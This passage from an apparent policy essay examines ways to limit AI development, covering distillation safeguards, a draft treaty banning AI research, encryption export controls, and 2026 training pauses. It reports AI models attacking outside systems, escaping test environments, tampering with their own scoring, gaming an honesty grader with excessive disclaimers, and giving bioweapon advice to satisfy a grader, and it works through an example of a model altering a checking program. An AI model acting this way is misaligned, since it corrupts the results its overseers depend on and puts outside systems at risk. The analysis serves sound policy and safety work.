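Beijing has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. China's Commerce Ministry issued a similar warning after the November chip rule, which it said violated understandings between the two presidents. Beijing has held back so far, and on 24 November it extended a pause on its own export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need (The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game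 on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*).

### Can anyone enforce a rule against distillation?

A model's answers are easier to control than text on the open web, because the company that runs the model decides who receives them. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that, by its own measurement, new safeguards had cut the reasoning that distillers extracted from Claude by 90% to 99%, while blocking fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests (The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). If the figures are right, a seller can enforce a data restriction against a determined customer without much disruption to legitimate users, which few of the restrictions on public text could do.

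The remaining 1% to 10% may still be useful. If Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges had fallen by the same proportion, between 1.5 million and 15 million would have got through. Even the lower number could be enough to teach some skills, since fine-tuning sometimes needs only about 1,000 examples. The safeguards would probably be a greater obstacle to a company that wants to copy a wide range of a model's abilities.

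One company's defences can also shift copying to other models. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and one from another laboratory. A US government testing centre later rated Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber operations. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around its new defences, and expects copiers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely. Anthropic wants other developers and cloud companies to adopt similar measures.

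A model's answers are also easy to copy once sold. Martindale describes direct extraction as fairly simple to stop, but says conversations bought from third parties are much harder to police. A student model can become a teacher, and if its developer publishes the weights, anyone can distil from it without permission. A rule against distillation protects new abilities for a while, as controls on unpublished laboratory data do, but becomes less effective as copies spread.

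A rule against unauthorised distillation is only partly targeted as a safety measure, because a student model trained with permission can be just as dangerous as one trained without it. The rule still has a safety rationale, since the teacher model's developer may have added monitoring and refusals that the student's developer leaves out, and Anthropic claims that users can easily bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards. A narrower rule could limit access only to the teacher's answers in dangerous fields, which would interfere less with ordinary distillation.

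A ban on training on other models' outputs would be hard to enforce, mainly because the training happens in another country. American officials cannot inspect a Chinese company's datasets, so a ban would reach only those who sell the outputs. Washington has some leverage over the buyers because it could refuse chip licences to companies it catches copying, but it has not used this leverage consistently. The Commerce Department approved 75,000 advanced chips for Alibaba in the months before American intelligence and security agencies named the company in their advisory. The threat would be weaker now that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China and Beijing is discouraging companies from buying them.

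## Limits on algorithms and pauses on kinds of training

Training methods improve every year, which weakens any cap on compute, so some people who want a lasting halt to AI development would restrict research on those methods too. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. In 2026, two leading developers also paused particular kinds of training after their models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. Those pauses are hard to classify as limits on compute, algorithms or data.

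### A treaty that would ban research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The treaty would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Governments cannot stop people from using weights that are already public, but they could prevent large modifications.

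These caps are strict, as some of the training runs described earlier show.

| Training run | Approximate FLOP | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | No oversight |
| Talkie | 2.0 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| One *Deep Ignorance* model | 3.1 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| Larger Olmo 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |

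Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could reach the lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), built its moratorium around compute. Scher and colleagues think a cap alone would fail. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that they assume, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold by itself. Their treaty therefore restricts four kinds of research:

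- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- methods for training across many small sites or evading the compute caps
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

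Inspectors would look for breaches partly in the training code. Any run above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique would suggest illegal research. Officials would also interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. If the United States and China agreed to inspect a suspected site, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in.

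Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people can advance frontier AI. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge.

#### What the draft does about data

The draft does not limit the amount, content or source of training data, and it gives no reason for this. It attributes AI progress to chips and algorithms. However, its definition of training methods includes data curation and generation, so a developer with a training run above 10²² FLOP could use only approved ways of filtering text or making synthetic examples. It would also have to show inspectors all the training code and data, and could lose permission for the run if it refused. The technical body might check the data for material that teaches dangerous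 tasks, such as automating AI research.

This leaves a gap for new data. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last decades, and during that time scientists would keep taking measurements and people would keep writing. A developer could train on this new material with an approved method and stay under the cap. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better data makes a model more capable at the same level of compute. The technical body could respond by lowering the caps, but the unused data would keep accumulating and be available to anyone who left the treaty.

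### Objections to a research ban

Ideas are harder to control than chips, and Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers could explore a new approach to AI without attracting attention. They expect most researchers to obey the law, and suggest starting with limits on funding and publication. These limits would probably slow open research a great deal, but would do much less to stop a secret government programme. They also could not withdraw the thousands of methods already published.

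It is also hard to predict which research will advance general AI. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, tested it mainly on translation, so an exemption for particular applications might have allowed the work. The technical body's head could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately for 30 days, but this would achieve little once a method had been published.

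A ban on publishing and teaching would restrict speech. American law has a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates the constitutional protection of free speech. A ban on AI methods would cover a much larger field with far more civilian researchers.

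A ban may block safety research. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, and the same method made chatbots commercially useful. *Deep Ignorance* and *Alignment Pretraining* tested new ways of choosing training data, using models that each took more than 10²² FLOP to train. Under the draft, both teams would have needed approval for their training runs and their data curation methods. The technical body could grant exemptions for safety work, but the United States or China could veto them.

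The halt is meant to give alignment research time to succeed. If aligned AI depends on algorithms that nobody has discovered, as Vanessa Kosoy believes, researchers must be free to look for them. But the same discoveries could make unaligned AI easier to build. A regulator would therefore have to permit the research and contain its results, which is harder than banning the research altogether.

### Encryption and model weights

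For much of the twentieth century, the United States tried to control strong encryption, a kind of algorithm, by treating it as a munition. Scher and colleagues note that arms-export rules held back private use of cryptography until 1996. Under these rules, the State Department in 1994 let the engineer Phil Karn export a book of printed encryption programs but not a disk containing the same programs.

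Individuals easily got around the export controls on encryption. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. In 1999 an appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech, though it withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The government relaxed most of the remaining rules in January 2000.

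Companies, however, generally complied. American software firms sold foreign customers weaker versions of their products, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days, mostly using borrowed computing time on about 120 workstations. Like a compute cap, the limit on key length became more outdated each year as computers improved.

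The weak versions also remained in widely used software after the government changed the rule. In 2015, 15 years after the change, researchers found that attackers could force many browsers and websites to fall back on export-grade encryption. Matthew Barnett's premise about lock-in lacked this kind of example, in which a rule's effects continue long after the rule has changed.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because encryption runs on any computer, while a frontier training method is of little use without thousands of chips. A government that controls chips can therefore tolerate some leakage of methods. MIRI's draft depends on combining chip controls with a research ban. Chip controls would no longer offer this protection if someone discovered a method that needed very little compute, which is the discovery the ban is mainly meant to prevent.

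A more recent American rule restricted trained models instead of the methods for making them. The Biden administration's worldwide chip rule of January 2025 would also have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, to many countries. Models with published weights were exempt. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

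A model's weights are the product of its data, methods and chips, so controlling the weights protects what a developer has learned from all three. At one byte per parameter, the weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up 671 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive, whereas its training text would fill tens of terabytes. A licence rule can stop a company from openly sending weights abroad, but it can't stop a thief from copying them. The rule never took effect, so it provides no evidence of how well companies would have complied.

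### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training in 2026 without any law requiring it. Both restricted reinforcement learning.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the training environments in use | About a month from April |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
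| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In response, the company first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also had early evidence that a new model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. Smaller training runs continued while the company tested its safeguards.

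OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted once new security requirements were in place, but on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The requirements include stronger isolation from the internet and automated monitoring of what models do with tools. If monitoring detects a likely serious breach and staff cannot rule it out within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the model activity it covers.

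OpenAI then tested how often its models would attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of simulated tests and Astra in none. The company credits several changes, from pretraining to more consistent scoring in reinforcement learning, so the result does not show how much the pause contributed.

Anthropic's pause on reinforcement learning followed three incidents in which Claude models accessed real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company used the time to build software that detects a model trying to escape its test environment. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August. Some training environments were still waiting for human review, and others for an updated version of the software.

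The company had already found problems with its environments. In February it discarded three days of training for its Mythos Preview model after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to raise its honesty score. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. During the April freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review.

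These were real restrictions on training, but each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, and such decisions are easy to reverse. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its means of controlling them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot adequately safeguard, but it makes that judgement itself.

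### An environment is both data and method

A training environment does not fit neatly into the division between compute, algorithms and data. It sets the task and scores the answer, while the model generates the attempts it learns from. Pausing an environment prevents that training data from being generated and removes part of the training procedure.

A small example shows how the two combine. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same task, and the training algorithm gives each attempt a weight of

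its score − the average score of the group.

Training makes behaviour with a positive weight more likely and behaviour with a negative weight less likely. Suppose a programming task is impossible because of a mistake in its design. Seven of eight attempts fail honestly and score 0. The eighth alters the program that checks the answer and scores 1. The average is 0.125, so the cheating attempt gets a weight of +0.875 and each honest attempt gets −0.125. Training therefore makes the model more likely to cheat. If the designers protect the checking program, all eight attempts score 0, every weight is 0, and the model learns nothing from the task.

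The training algorithm is the same in both cases, and the compute and even the model's eight attempts could be too. Only the scoring differs, so neither filtering dangerous subjects out of text nor capping compute would prevent the problem. A compute cap limits the number of operations, whatever behavior the training rewards.

Anthropic tested how much such faults matter by training a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found vulnerable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's released models.

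This is strong evidence that bad environments can cause dangerous behaviour, but the model trained on environments chosen for their faults, so the experiment does not show how many faulty environments a normal mixture can contain before harm appears. Anthropic suspects that remaining faults contributed to its July incidents but does not think they were the only cause. It also reports that environments designed to teach good conduct can greatly reduce cheating. Banning whole categories of environments could therefore remove some of the training that makes a model safer, much as a ban on writing about AI risk could remove helpful examples.

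If a government limited text but ignored training environments, developers would also be free to shift towards reinforcement learning, as some participants in the 2022 debate predicted they would.

### Could a law limit training environments?

The simplest law would ban training environments by subject, such as those that reward a model for breaking into computers. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability without such tasks, and a ban that also covered ordinary programming tasks would damage useful training.

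A law could instead ban training environments that reward cheating. This is closer to the problem Anthropic found, but a fault may go unnoticed until a model exploits it. A strong model might alter the checking program on its first attempt, even if a weaker one never noticed that it could. An inspector therefore could not rely on a single certification of an environment for every later model. Anthropic says this kind of cheating becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

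Rules about procedure would be easier to write. They could require developers to keep a register of environments, test each one with the model that will use it, and stop training when monitors detect cheating. Anthropic already does much of this, but its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. An auditor should therefore examine the dismissed warnings as well as the environments that failed.

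If faults were common, outside inspectors could find one by sampling far fewer environments than the number of documents they would need to sample to find rare pretraining text. If 10% of a company's environments were faulty and inspectors recognised every fault, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty environment. If they recognised only half of the faults, they would need 59 for the same chance of finding one. Finding a type of document that appears once in every 100,000 would take a sample of about 300,000. If only one environment in 1,000 were faulty, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000, and each could take much longer to check than a page of text.

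Inspectors would also need to know that the register was complete. Environments are software and leave no physical trace that distinguishes them from other programs. Inspectors could compare the register with records of chip use and repeat parts of the training, much as Hausenloy and colleagues suggest for datasets. MIRI's draft would give inspectors the training code and data before a run begins, but in reinforcement learning the model generates most of the data during the run. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the environments first and then sample the model's attempts during training.

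Testing the finished model is a further check but cannot replace inspection. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests did not show how severe the misalignment behind its incidents was. It has since added a test in which the assigned task has no legitimate solution, to see whether the model stops or looks for another target.

#### Safety cases before training

OpenAI has since proposed that developers prepare a safety case for frontier training. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a model, including training, and to releasing it.

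For reinforcement learning, a developer could argue in a safety case that the environments rarely reward cheating, that the model cannot reach outside systems, and that monitors would stop the run if it did. A regulator could refuse permission if the evidence was weak. The regulator would not have to decide whether an environment is data or an algorithm, because the developer would have to defend the whole training run.

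The argument is difficult because it concerns a model that does not exist yet. Smaller runs like OpenAI's in August partly solve this by letting a company look for bad behaviour before committing to a large run. They could still miss a fault that only the larger model can exploit. A regulator would therefore need access to the monitoring records during the run and the power to stop training it had already approved.

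Such a rule would bind only developers in the regulator's jurisdiction. A company elsewhere could keep using faulty environments, or distil a model trained in them without access to the environments. But a safety rule for environments would depend less on foreign cooperation than a rule meant to keep knowledge scarce, because repairing an environment makes the developer's own model less likely to attack other systems, whatever its competitors do.
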